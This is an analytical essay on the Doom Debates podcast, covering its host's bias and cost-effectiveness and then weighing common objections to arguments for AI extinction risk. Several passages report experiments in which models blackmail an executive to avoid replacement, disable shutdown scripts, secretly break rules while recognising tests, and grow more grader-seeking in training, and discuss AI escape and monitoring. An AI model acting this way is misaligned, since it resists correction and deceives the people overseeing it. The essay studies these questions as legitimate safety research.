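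Duvenaud and Shapira agree that people may lose control, but they expect it to happen in different ways. Shapira thinks AI systems will outthink humanity within a few years, and that people will then find they can't take back control. If he is right, there may be little time for Duvenaud's slower process to matter. If progress is slower, or if engineers learn to make AI obedient, Duvenaud's danger becomes the more important one. It also calls for different remedies, because better alignment research would not stop companies and governments from replacing people. Shapira now claims that the outcome is lethal even with aligned superintelligence, which comes close to Duvenaud's view.

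Duvenaud's argument is weaker on extinction than on loss of power. Many people in history have lived under rulers who didn't need their consent, and most survived. He also needs to show why institutions run by AI would let people die. One possible reason is that competition for land and energy could be so fierce that any institution that left some for people would lose out.

### The host is also a party

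On most episodes, Shapira runs the debate and argues one side of it. Nagel prepares the outlines, contacts the guests and edits the recordings, which takes about twelve hours for a typical episode. His P(doom) is about 75 percent, even higher than Shapira's. Most of the show's funding comes from viewers who want to help it "lower P(Doom)". Everyone with power over the final recording therefore has a reason to want one side to do well.

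Shapira is open about his bias. He says he wants the show to increase support for AI safety laws and protests. He has known Yudkowsky for about twenty years, and in his *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* he recalls visiting once a week for perhaps eight weeks in 2009 to sit beside Yudkowsky and keep him working. He replies to critics that people who dismiss the danger already have plenty of friendly hosts, and that his show makes it "more of a fair fight". He also claims to look for the crux of a disagreement rather than try to score points. Before debating Hanson, he practiced by recording himself arguing Hanson's side, and he recommends a list of the best arguments against his own view.

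This is a good answer to the charge of misleading viewers, but Shapira still has the advantages of being host. He often takes guests through a fixed list of objections that he calls the "Doom Train" and asks where they get off. The guest then has to defend that objection, while Shapira's own P(doom) of 50 percent gets less attention. Masrani and Chugg avoided this by making him defend the idea of having a P(doom) at all, which is partly why their debate is more revealing than most. After the Hanson debate, Shapira advised casual readers to start with his own "highlights and analysis".

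Guests with their own shows have some protection against unfair editing. Chugg and Masrani also released the debate to their own listeners, so any misleading cut would have been easy to expose. The subject of a reaction episode lacks this protection but can still respond. Shapira once spent nearly two hours reacting to an interview with Scott Aaronson, and in the episode's title he called OpenAI's approach to safety fake, clueless, reckless and insane. Aaronson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, recommended the video and praised even the parts that harshly criticized him.

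Shapira has said he eventually wants to moderate debates between other people. In August 2024 he was planning to moderate one on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI. In 2026 a supporter suggested ending each debate with both sides saying what evidence would change their minds, then checking the answers later. Shapira said he would try it with some guests. It would also be a useful check on him, because he would have to commit to an answer too.

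### What is it worth?

*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), the most detailed outside assessment of Doom Debates, ranked it near the bottom of ten channels for cost-effectiveness. Abramovitch and Chen multiplied each channel's viewing time by scores for how influential the audience is, how well the videos convey their message, and how far the assessor agrees with that message. They then divided the result by the channel's cost, including a salary for people who worked unpaid. Abramovitch said that counting unpaid time hurt Doom Debates "quite severely".

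A commenter under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, another copy of the study, said that Doom Debates came third from last. The commenter then ranked the channels in three other ways, and the show came last each time. It got about one view per dollar, compared with 36 for AI In Context. But the commenter thought the rankings undervalued the show, because most of its value lay in the chance that it would become very popular. Shapira agreed, arguing that a project with large early costs looks bad in its first year and that the method would also have given a young Nvidia a low score.

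That defence is reasonable, but almost any new channel could use it, and most never become popular, so the show's later figures are a better test. Viewers now watch 20,000 hours a month and the show spends $150,000 a year, which works out to about 96 minutes per dollar, not counting Shapira's unpaid time or the podcast downloads. Abramovitch estimated that buying YouTube advertisements would get about 8 minutes per dollar, and that paying people the average world wage to watch would get 10. The show does much better than either, though these minutes aren't comparable with the study's adjusted scores.

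The study has limits as a judgement on debates. Channels get a higher third score if they agree with the assessor, so a one-sided lecture can score higher than a fair argument. Chen also works at Manifund, which handles donations to Doom Debates, so he isn't entirely an outsider. He pointed out that Shapira's interview with Vitalik Buterin had a benefit that viewing time doesn't measure, because it put Buterin's views on record and gave him an occasion to think about what to do, even if few people watched.

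Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and podcasts about AI safety, reviewed the show in its first months as a possible donor. He admired Shapira's patience but feared that the word "doom" and the confrontational format would make a technical field look like an apocalyptic cult. He also thought Shapira had hurt his cause in an earlier debate with Guillaume Verdon by repeating one question about the inputs and outputs of Verdon's computing hardware. Trazzi wrote that the question was fair, but that viewers got the impression Shapira wasn't engaging with Verdon's plan. Shapira called that debate his worst. He kept the show's name because his early audience liked it, but said he might choose a more serious one, such as "AI Safety Roundtable", if the show grew.

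Eneasz Brodski, a podcaster who shares many of Shapira's views, questioned whether to spread alarm at all. He had seen people's lives become harder once they believed in doom. When Shapira asked whether he would snap his fingers to give 95 percent of the world's population a P(doom) of 95 percent, Brodski said, "Honestly, I might not."

Trazzi asked what viewers were supposed to do once the show convinced them, and suggested surveying how far their opinions had moved. Shapira promised to run surveys and to count how many viewers joined PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. His fundraising pages from 2026 include figures for viewing hours, downloads and donations, but no survey results or count of viewers who joined PauseAI.

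## Which objections keep coming back, and do the stock replies answer them?

In June 2025 Doom Debates released an episode covering the whole Doom Train, Liron Shapira's list of 83 "stops" where people reject the argument for doom. He groups them under headings such as "AGI isn't coming soon", "AI won't be a physical threat", "Intelligence yields moral goodness" and "We have a safe AI development process". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can.) The episode lasts 28 minutes, an average of about 20 seconds per stop.

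The list lays out the disagreement well, but a doom proponent wrote it, and it expects guests to justify rejecting the argument. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, put the burden of proof on the proponent instead. She set out the case for doom premise by premise, beginning with the claim that superhuman systems are likely to pursue goals, and listed the gaps she saw in it.

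Some objections rarely come up. One early guest thought an AI would never risk attacking humanity, because even a 99.9 percent chance of winning would be too low. Other objections come up so often that Shapira has a stock reply to each. In the Doom Debates episode *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, the podcaster Donal O'Doherty played devil's advocate and put the major ones to him for about half an hour.

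### Will current methods hit a ceiling?

In a 2024 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said AI had improved steadily for 80 years, through booms and slumps. Each time it mastered a new task, he said, people announced that general intelligence was near, then found that the advance was limited to that task. He expected no sudden jump this time either.

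Casado's reason was that the world is "heavy-tailed". Most Google searches repeat common queries, but most distinct queries are rare. A system that learns from past examples will cope with most of what it meets but struggle with most of what is new. He gave the example of self-driving cars. One had driven itself through a desert race 20 years earlier, yet after nearly $100 billion of investment, he said, the economics of a driverless ride were still three times worse than Uber's. He thought AI was good at producing content and forming emotional connections, but he had not seen it work as a "general knowledge worker".

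Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, replied that he could no longer say what AI couldn't do. Ten years earlier, he said, he would have named drawing a picture from a description or holding a conversation in English. He accused Casado of setting AI's limits at whatever it could already do, arguing that nobody had predicted AI would be able to make art before it could do office work. He also said that the driver accounts for about 60 percent of the cost of a ride, so a car that really drives itself will eventually be cheaper.

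Shapira's difficulty in naming a limit doesn't prove there isn't one. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), agrees that nobody can point to a clear limit, but concludes that people should keep wide margins of error. The current approach may keep working, or something may turn out to be harder than expected.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models recall plans similar to ones they have read and can't reliably work out new ones. To test this, his group gave models simple puzzles about stacking blocks, then replaced the words for the moves with unrelated words. The models' success rate collapsed, though the logic was unchanged and a real planner would have done just as well. In September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model solved about half of the disguised puzzles. Kambhampati had also proposed pairing a language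 model with a separate program that checks its plans. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from a similar pairing of a model and a proof checker. Even if he was right about the limits of models on their own, those limits don't necessarily apply to a model paired with a checker.

Shapira reissued his reply to Casado on 21 May 2026 and said that his own claims had aged well, which was true of his claims about capabilities. The next day, in the livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, he discussed an OpenAI model that had just disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Casado had said that such models give "the average response", but averaging can't explain a result that no mathematician had found. Casado had also said that he didn't yet see AI producing broad economic value. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $44 billion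 a year.

Shapira's record on economic effects is worse. His unemployment forecast failed, and in the May livestream he also reported losing about $10,000 on short-dated options, which he had bought hoping that Amazon and Google shares would rise within days or weeks. Casado's heavy tail of unusual cases may help explain why jobs change more slowly than test scores. Such cases make up much of a job, and an employer can't dismiss a worker until the AI handles most of them too. As of late 2026, AI can do a lot of office work but can't simply take over a typical office worker's whole job.

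The ceiling objection has also changed. At the LessOnline conference in June 2026, a participant named Igor argued that each advance takes exponentially more electricity, and that a superintelligence might need more than Earth can supply. Shapira answered that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so far more efficient designs must be possible. Igor doubted that they would arrive before 2032. Shapira conceded this but said that 2032 was still soon. He told a later challenger that "soon" meant within ten years, but that even 2050 would be "pretty soon". On that timeline, a ceiling on today's methods hardly affects his argument, because people would have about 25 years to find better ones, though it does affect how urgently governments need to act.

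*The Bullseye Framework*, a written case against doom, makes an objection that doesn't depend on any ceiling on AI capabilities. To kill everyone, an AI would have to be able to defeat everyone, and AI systems will probably remain flawed outside the areas they are best at, as human specialists are. Progress in mathematics doesn't refute this, because an AI could prove theorems that no human can and still misjudge how an army would respond to an attack.

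### Can software hurt anyone?

A listener called Danny sent Shapira a good version of the second objection in June 2024. A great football coach knows exactly what his players should do, but he would lose with a team of chimpanzees, or with players who refused to cooperate. Like the coach, an AI without a robot army has to act through others, and knowing what people should do is only a small part of getting them to do it. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* similarly wrote that an AI might know how to make anything and still need humans to build the factory.

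Shapira usually replies that people will help an AI without realising it. In his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a business owner asking a future model how to make more money. The model writes a program, the owner presses enter, and the program does far more than the owner wanted. He added that a superintelligence could manipulate everybody on the internet at once.

A coach also has to work with the squad he has, while an AI could choose from billions of people and hire spares. Suppose a plan needs 20 people to do one task each, and each person is 90 percent reliable. The chance that all 20 tasks succeed is only 12 percent. If two people work separately on each task, it rises to 82 percent. But every extra person might go to the police. If each has a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does rises from 33 percent with 20 people to 55 percent with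 40.

Software can do serious physical harm through people, since criminals already recruit accomplices they never meet. But an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. Mike Israetel and Shapira discussed this dependence on human labour in their 2025 debate. It protects people only until robots can do the work, and in 2024 Shapira thought a robot that could unload a dishwasher was much less than ten years away. Danny's objection is therefore a good reason to expect a delay but not permanent safety.

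### Do smarter minds become kinder?

The economist Scott Sumner, who puts the probability of AI doom fairly low, debated Shapira in 2025 on whether AI will have a moral compass. At LessOnline a year later, Peter Clark argued from the audience that a mind comparable to a human brain starts to care about things as well as know them. Clark said that people value life more as they become more intelligent, so a superintelligence would value it even more than we do, whatever its programmers wanted.

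Shapira (2026) answered with the orthogonality thesis. He described an AI whose goal is for all humans to be dead. The AI compares the world with that goal, finds that some humans are still alive, and works out what to do about it, none of which requires it to be stupid.

The reply refutes Clark's claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but a more careful optimist would say only that intelligence makes kindness more likely. Education and long reflection have led many people to oppose slavery and cruelty to animals. If moral truths exist and a clever mind can discover them, as it can in mathematics, a superintelligence might know them better than anyone. Shapira's murderous AI would then be possible but rare.

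The weak point is the assumption that knowing what is right leads to caring about it. A con artist may understand a victim's feelings perfectly and use that knowledge to rob them. Anthropic researchers saw something similar in an experiment published in June 2025. They put AI models in charge of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong but attempted it anyway. The scenario was artificial, but it shows that a system can recognise a moral rule without following it.

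Arguments about morality do shift some people's estimates. Liam Robins, a mathematics student, started a 2025 debate with Shapira at a P(doom) of 3 percent. The two argued heatedly about morality, and by the end Robins's estimate had doubled to about 6 percent, which was still much closer to the optimists' estimates than to his host's.

### Could people just switch it off?

One objection is that people could just switch a dangerous AI off. That is easy if they know they need to and know which computer it is running on. The simplest version of the objection assumes a single machine with a plug. A LessOnline participant called Slava offered a better version. Slava said that much recent progress has come from getting AI agents to work in teams, with written reasoning and a clear division of responsibility, as in a company. Weaker AIs can read the messages and raise the alarm, Slava argued, so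 people would learn of a plot in time to stop it.

Shapira agreed that an organisation of this kind would be easy to inspect, but he worried about a system that behaved like a computer virus. Virus writers have often lost control of programs that spread further than they intended. He said that a superintelligence trying to copy itself would avoid working in ways that people could read, and that by then nobody could regain control of it.

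The comparison with viruses is less frightening than it sounds. A virus is a tiny program that runs on almost any computer, whereas a leading AI model needs racks of expensive chips, which are available in a limited number of places. People have also cleaned up after every virus so far. Shapira's reply also assumes that a very capable AI has already escaped, while Slava was explaining how people might catch it earlier. The reply would answer Slava better if it explained why the warning signs would not appear while the AI was still weak.

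Some evidence suggests that an AI may resist being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the script, in some cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. A model can't finish the problems if the computer is off, so it could resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. The researchers could still stop the models from outside, so the experiment showed a tendency to resist shutdown but not an ability to prevent it.

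People may also be reluctant to use an off switch that works. If hospitals and banks come to depend on an AI, turning it off because of an ambiguous warning would do certain damage to prevent harm that might not happen, so people might wait too long.

### Is alignment turning out to be easy?

Quintin Pope was a fifth-year doctoral student researching alignment at Oregon State University when he debated Shapira in October 2023. In the debate transcript, Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope says that two methods had probably solved alignment a couple of years earlier. One trains a model to imitate human examples. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

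Pope compared alignment to car suspension. The suspension from a 1960s car might fail in a modern sports car, but engineers know how to design suspension, and they improve it along with the rest of the car. He saw no reason to expect AI's abilities to suddenly leap so far ahead that every alignment technique broke. He didn't claim that the methods of 2023 would work perfectly on a superintelligence, but he thought they would work well enough to prevent extinction if people built the kinds he considered most likely. He put P(doom) at 4 percent.

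Shapira's stock reply is that people can rate only what they understand. In his hypothetical, a future model shows a rater a string of DNA and asks whether to put it into an organism. The rater sees nothing wrong and approves it, and two days later everyone dies. Shapira also pointed out that OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough for a superintelligence. Pope thought OpenAI was giving too little weight to the evidence.

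He then asked where the model would have learned so much bioengineering. In his view, a model becomes good at something only through data that separates good performance from bad, and people can understand at least part of that data. A model that writes moving poetry, for example, must have learned from poems that somebody marked as moving, or from trying out poems to see which made people cry. If so, a model's skills can't far exceed people's ability to judge them.

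Most of the debate was about whether a mind can reason beyond what is in its data. Shapira told Pope to imagine surveying the Earth a million years ago, when fish were good at swimming and beavers at building dams, and asked who would have predicted that one species would go to the moon. Pope said he could have, because nearly everything a beaver learns is lost when it dies, so a species that could pass on its learning would advance enormously faster. That explains why humans advanced so quickly without implying that AI will do the same. It was a better answer than the question usually gets, and at the end Shapira said he had updated slightly and found survival a little less impossible to imagine.

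Pope predicted that within five years AI would know every useful programming library and write code very quickly and cheaply. This had largely come true by 2026, two years early. But progress in mathematics has weakened the link he drew between ability and human judgement. A proof checker can verify proofs that no person understands, so a model can practise far beyond the level of the people who trained it. No such checker exists for honesty, so abilities that a machine can grade may grow faster than good behaviour, which people still have to judge.

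Tests of recent models show that alignment isn't solved in the ordinary sense of the word. Besides the blackmail and shutdown experiments, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, studied models that secretly broke rules, for example by withholding information. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13 percent of tests, and in 0.4 percent after the researchers trained it to reason about rules against deception. Pope could call this successful suspension engineering. But the model had also become more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which the researchers found accounted for part of the improvement.

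At LessOnline, an optimist called Ishan argued that a new network has no inclination to kill or to save anyone. He said that Claude lies about having written good code because its makers accidentally rewarded the appearance of good coding, not because it has a secret purpose. Shapira had compared AI to a student who gets an A by spotting the answers in a reflection. Both men were describing a badly designed reward, but Shapira expects the student to do something else entirely once nobody is marking. When Ishan asked for evidence of this, Shapira compared superintelligence to the first life on Earth, another powerful process that would have been hard to foresee. The comparison shows that surprising outcomes are possible, but it gives no reason to expect the one Shapira predicts.

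In *Will we get alignment by default*, Lermen debates Adrià, an optimist who goes further than Ishan. Adrià thinks that some models, such as Claude Opus 3, are good "to their core", and that each generation can help align the next, up to superintelligence. Lermen replies that people may get only one attempt and that today's methods are too weak to scale. Adrià's plan depends on each generation being honest about its successor's faults. A small fault that one generation misses could pass to the next, which might be better at hiding it. Commenters under *Against Doom and Pause AI* raised the same worry, and one cited researcher Ryan Greenblatt's essay "Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me".

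In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) want doom proponents to name evidence that could count against their view. A commenter objected that insisting on one kind of evidence is a way of dodging an argument. Barnett and colleagues still have a point about consistency. If blackmail in a test counts as evidence for doom, millions of harmless conversations must count against it, at least a little. A proponent can fairly say that a weak system's harmless behaviour reveals little about a strong one, but the same then applies to its misbehaviour.

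Even a complete technical solution to alignment would leave people who want to misuse AI. A reader of Pope's written *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* asked what would happen if somebody deliberately rewarded an AI for bad actions. In the debate, Pope replied that computing power matters more than malice, and that a lone villain would face aligned AIs with perhaps a million times as much computing power. Shapira's stock reply is the "goal engine", which compares a powerful AI to a car's engine. The engine can drive the car anywhere and the steering wheel is a separate part, so he argues that anyone who builds a powerful AI is one small change away from a dangerous one. When a caller told him in May 2026 that this was a weak argument because an aligned superintelligence would stop such people, Shapira granted that it persuades few listeners. He also accepted that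 an aligned superintelligence with no rivals could keep everyone safe, which is a large concession, though it would leave the world with a single ruler.

### Will everyone advance together?

Hanson answered Yudkowsky on Bankless in 2023 and developed his case further in a July 2024 debate with Shapira. He thinks human-level AI could be a century away. He tracks the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people, which has risen slowly. When growth sped up in the past, with farming and then with industry, the change was visible as it happened, and small parts of the world rarely outgrew the rest for long. He therefore expects AI to spread gradually through many firms and countries, leaving time to test each system and fix what goes wrong.

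Hanson and Shapira disagree about why people are powerful. In Shapira's *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* (2024), Hanson says that humanity's superpower is culture, the ability to copy useful things from one another, and that big brains existed for half a million years before growth took off. Shapira thinks the power lies in the individual brain. He gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, without the books and games that human players pass on. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" in Shapira's sense is only a name for being good at everything. He had already made fun of the idea in an essay called "The Betterness Explosion", which Shapira links to under *Richard Hanania vs Liron Shapira*.

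AlphaZero shows that culture isn't always necessary, but chess has fixed rules and a program can play millions of games in a day. A company or laboratory has to wait for real-world results. Hanson's theory fits that kind of work better, and it gives him a reason to doubt that one AI could quickly get far ahead of everyone else.

In his most effective reply, Shapira accepts Hanson's history but asks who "the world" includes. Humans grew together because they could trade with and cared about one another. Horses stopped sharing in that growth once engines replaced them, and the Tasmanian tiger died out in 1936. A tiger watching the Industrial Revolution would have had decades of warning, but its genes would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to adapt. Hanson answered that tigers had no councils to monitor threats and coordinate a response. He is right that people can react far faster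 than genes can adapt, but they may still not react fast enough.

Hanson's own forecast makes this doubtful. He expects the economy's doubling time to fall at some point from about 15 years to about two months, with the transition taking perhaps five years. Once the economy doubles every two months, it grows 64-fold in a year. If a government took two years to pass a law, the economy would by then be 4,096 times larger than when work on the law began. Growth can be gradual in Hanson's sense, with no single machine pulling ahead, and still be too fast for politicians to keep up.

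Jobs data may also be a poor warning sign. Shapira's failed forecast about unemployment fits Hanson's view, since he would see no break in the trend yet. But AI went from struggling with schoolwork to settling old mathematical conjectures without such a break in employment, so anyone watching only jobs would have missed that progress. Tracking both capabilities and employment would be sensible, since the first shows what AI can do and the second shows how much the world has handed over to it. The optimistic view persists. In Shapira's 2026 livestream *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase*, for instance, a guest called Lee Cyrano argues that superintelligence won't matter for decades.

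Hanson also expects law to protect people. He said travellers ask whether a country has much crime, not whether its inhabitants share their values. Shapira countered with the example of his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson replied that laws can change suddenly, and that even in 1935 a week's visit to Germany might have been safe. That answer helps only people who can leave, and humanity couldn't leave a world run by AI. Hanson's better, more practical suggestion is that people and AIs should share courts, banks and employers, because groups with separate institutions find it easier to turn on each other.

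### Is a long argument a weak one?

Hanson's P(doom) of less than 1 percent comes from listing what has to go wrong. A weak system improves itself enormously, and people fail to stop it. It is capable in many fields, has goals and acts on them. It doesn't obey its owners, and its values have drifted away from theirs. Finally, no other AI opposes it. If each of these seven things has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is

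0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8 percent.

A scenario that requires many steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If extinction requires every step, a skeptic seems to need to refute only one.

Shapira called this a known trick because he could also use it to make survival look hopeless, by listing everything survival requires, such as excellent security at laboratories and government intervention at the right moments. Hanson fairly replied that if the steps are not independent, Shapira should name the underlying event that makes them happen together. Shapira later named the rapid improvement itself. Once an AI has become vastly more capable and has goals of its own, a failure to control it is no longer a separate unlikely event.

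The result depends heavily on such links between the steps:

| Assumption | Chance that every step happens |
|---|---|
| Seven independent steps at 50% | 0.8% |
| First step at 50%, and if it happens, the other six at 90% each | 27% |
| Ten independent steps at 90% | 35% |
| Ten steps, either all at 99% or all at 81%, with even odds | 51% |
| Ten independent steps at 99% | 90% |

The fourth row shows why doom proponents say that multiplying hedged guesses gives too low an answer. Suppose a person can't decide between two pictures. In one, AI is so hard to control that each of ten steps is 99 percent likely. In the other, each is 81 percent likely. If the person uses the average, 90 percent, for every step, multiplying gives 35 percent. But the whole chain is 90 percent likely in the first picture and 12 percent likely in the second, so the correct average is 51 percent. Someone who is 99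 percent sure of each step but says 90 to sound reasonable makes a similar error.

That defence works only if the steps are likely, because overestimates compound across the steps just as underestimates do. If a proponent gives each of ten steps a 90 percent chance when the right figure is 70, the total comes out at 35 percent instead of 3.

Skeptics can also reach a low probability of doom by listing many reasons for hope and multiplying together the chances that each one fails. Hanania, a political writer who debated Shapira in 2025, did this, and a reader objected that the result approaches zero automatically as the list grows. Ten independent reasons, each with a 20 percent chance of saving us, leave an 11 percent chance of doom, and twenty leave 1 percent. But "AI will need us" and "AI will want to trade with us" are nearly the same reason, so treating them as independent makes the estimate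 too low.

Doom proponents sometimes multiply probabilities carelessly too, as Connor Leahy did if the risk from new technologies falls over time. The same reader described a gun that fires if a coin of unknown fairness lands on heads. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or to never land on heads, the first flip has a 25 percent chance of firing the gun. After five safe flips, the chance that the coin is fair drops to 1 in 33, and the chance that the next flip fires the gun drops to about 1.5 percent. Survival is therefore evidence about the risk, though only weak evidence when the risk is extinction.

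The proponents' other answer is that many routes lead to the same end. If an AI has ten independent ways to defeat humanity and each has only a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Proving one of them impossible lowers this only to 61 percent. So even if Hotz was right about nanobots, people would not be much safer.

However, routes can share a requirement. Suppose all ten require an AI with goals its makers did not intend, and the chance of such an AI is 30 percent. The total is then 0.3 × 0.65, or about 20 percent, and adding more routes can't raise it above 30 percent. A skeptic who shows that the shared requirement won't be met rules out every route. Skeptics therefore waste their effort arguing against foom and nanobots, which Yudkowsky's case doesn't need, and proponents can't use "many routes" to defend a claim that all the routes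 depend on.

Shapira's short version of the Doom Train comes close to listing the steps that the routes to doom share. In *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*, he asks the programmer Casey Muratori whether AI can become ridiculously powerful, whether it will preserve humanity, and whether it will seek power. Pope's objection targets the second question, so it threatens the argument more than most of the other 82 stops could. David Duvenaud's scenario of gradual loss of control avoids this objection, since people could lose their influence even to obedient machines, but it still requires very capable AI. Yudkowsky's treaty is meant to block the one step that every route shares by stopping anyone from building such an AI.

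## Do the analogies used by doom proponents prove anything?

Yudkowsky used human evolution as an analogy to argue that nobody can choose an AI's goals, since he had no superintelligence to use as an example. His other analogies involved chess programs, suns, aliens and lottery tickets. Skeptics also used analogies, such as Hotz's "chicken man".

An analogy can help listeners understand a claim. It can also show that something is possible, which takes only one real case. It can be evidence that something is likely, but only if the two things are alike in the ways that matter. *analogy bank for ai safety* gives an example of this last use: governments regulate cigarettes, which may do more harm than good, so they should also regulate AI, which may do the same. A critic can agree about cigarettes and still deny that AI resembles them closely enough. One such difference may be enough to defeat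 the analogy as evidence, even if it still illustrates the claim despite many.

### Ice cream and contraception

Yudkowsky gave the evolution analogy on Bankless, and he and Soares used it again in their 2025 book. In full, it goes like this:

1. Over millions of generations, natural selection favoured whatever made our ancestors leave more copies of their genes.
2. The result was not people who want to spread their genes. It was people who like sex, honey and fatty meat, because those tastes once led to more children.
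3. When people's surroundings changed, they kept the tastes, but the tastes had different results. People invented contraception, and also ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than anything their ancestors could find.
4. Engineers train an AI in a similar way, through many small adjustments that raise its score on some measure.
5. The AI may therefore end up wanting things that merely went along with a high score in training. Once it has new options, it may pursue them in ways that nobody intended.

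Yudkowsky's "wild guess" at such a want was that an AI trained to predict people might come to like tiny imitation people that are easier to predict than real ones.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* begins with the obvious objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals. It grants that the argument doesn't need evolution to have goals, since reproductive success can serve as the score.

The evolution analogy shows that a system optimised for one thing can fail to want that thing. In his most careful version, Yudkowsky said that no law of nature or mathematics rules this out, and the single example of humans is enough to prove it. AI research has its own examples, such as a game-playing agent that engineers rewarded for collecting a coin but that learned to run to the right instead.

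It is much more doubtful that the analogy also shows unwanted goals are likely. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist says he keeps returning to evolution because it is the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence. That is a reason to study evolution closely, but one case can't show how often such a process would produce unwanted goals.

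### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope's written reply to the Bankless interview makes the most important criticism. He divides any learning system into three levels:

| Level | In a human | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genes | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections in the brain | Weights, the numbers inside the network |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

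Natural selection acts on the genome, whereas gradient descent can directly adjust every weight in a neural network. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, which hold about 6 billion bits of information. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 of them. That is too little for selection to set each connection individually, so a child has to learn most things afresh.

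Pope concludes that ancient and modern people are separate systems that each learned in a different environment, rather than one trained system placed in two environments, so it is no surprise that they behave differently. Doom proponents want to know how a single trained AI will behave when it meets something new, and Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about that from evolution.

He also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genes, so selection couldn't make them care about spreading their genes. He compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can choose only the shape of its body at takeoff. A language model, by contrast, was trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value.

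Pope thinks that what a person learns within one lifetime is a closer match for AI training. People come to want ice cream because they eat it and their brains reward them. He draws the lesson "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", though he admits this isn't easy. Barnett and colleagues also prefer the comparison with human learning. They argue that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

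Doom proponents also cite evolution as a precedent for a sudden jump in ability. Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, as he later did to Shapira, that humans leapt ahead by passing on what they learned. He adds that AI developers don't throw away most of what their systems learn, so he doesn't expect a similar jump.

### The replies to Pope

One reply is that knowing what your maker wanted is different from caring about it. People have known about genes for over a century and still use contraception. Pope could answer that people learned about genes long after selection had shaped their tastes, while an AI is exposed to human values during training. That difference in timing removes one obstacle, but training still has to make the AI care about those values.

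Another defender gave up the argument that AIs will be misaligned because humans are misaligned with evolution. He instead used evolution to point out features of AI training that could produce unwanted goals, which people can then study without referring to evolution. A critic asked why anyone would choose such a disputed example for this. The critic added that the analogy had never helped anybody predict how a training method behaves, so the one prediction drawn from it, doom, deserved little trust.

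The comparison with human learning is also only partly reassuring. Children often learn to obey rules only when adults are watching. They are also born with evolved drives, including some sympathy for others, that an AI doesn't start with.

*selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests dogs as a better comparison. Breeders decide which behaviour to favour, as AI companies do, and most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. According to the essay, though, a superintelligent dog probably wouldn't be safe, because it might replace humans with owners who would love it and play with it more than we do.

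The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about people. He thought that if careful breeders selected humans for friendliness and obedience, the method would probably work across the present range of human ability, and perhaps far beyond it, before breaking down.

A staff member at Yudkowsky's institute, speaking personally, replied with an analogy to tigers. A tiger is bright orange, but deer can't easily tell orange from green, so the coat hides it from them. There was little selection pressure on how the coat looks to animals with better colour vision. By the same reasoning, AI developers shape only the behaviour they check, and the rest can turn out strangely.

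A critic who also believes AI may kill everyone thought this reply left out an important point, that training tends to find simple systems rather than picking at random among all those that pass the tests. The critic wanted proponents to explain whether the simplest system that fits the training data would be dangerous, which an analogy to tigers can't show.

### Experiments on what models learn to want

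Experiments on AI models are more relevant than analogies to animals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether a model does what its developers want or whatever it predicts will earn a high score. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behaviour during training.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 during capability training that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

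| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so further training made the model much more sensitive to the grader's perceived preference. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. The researchers also studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

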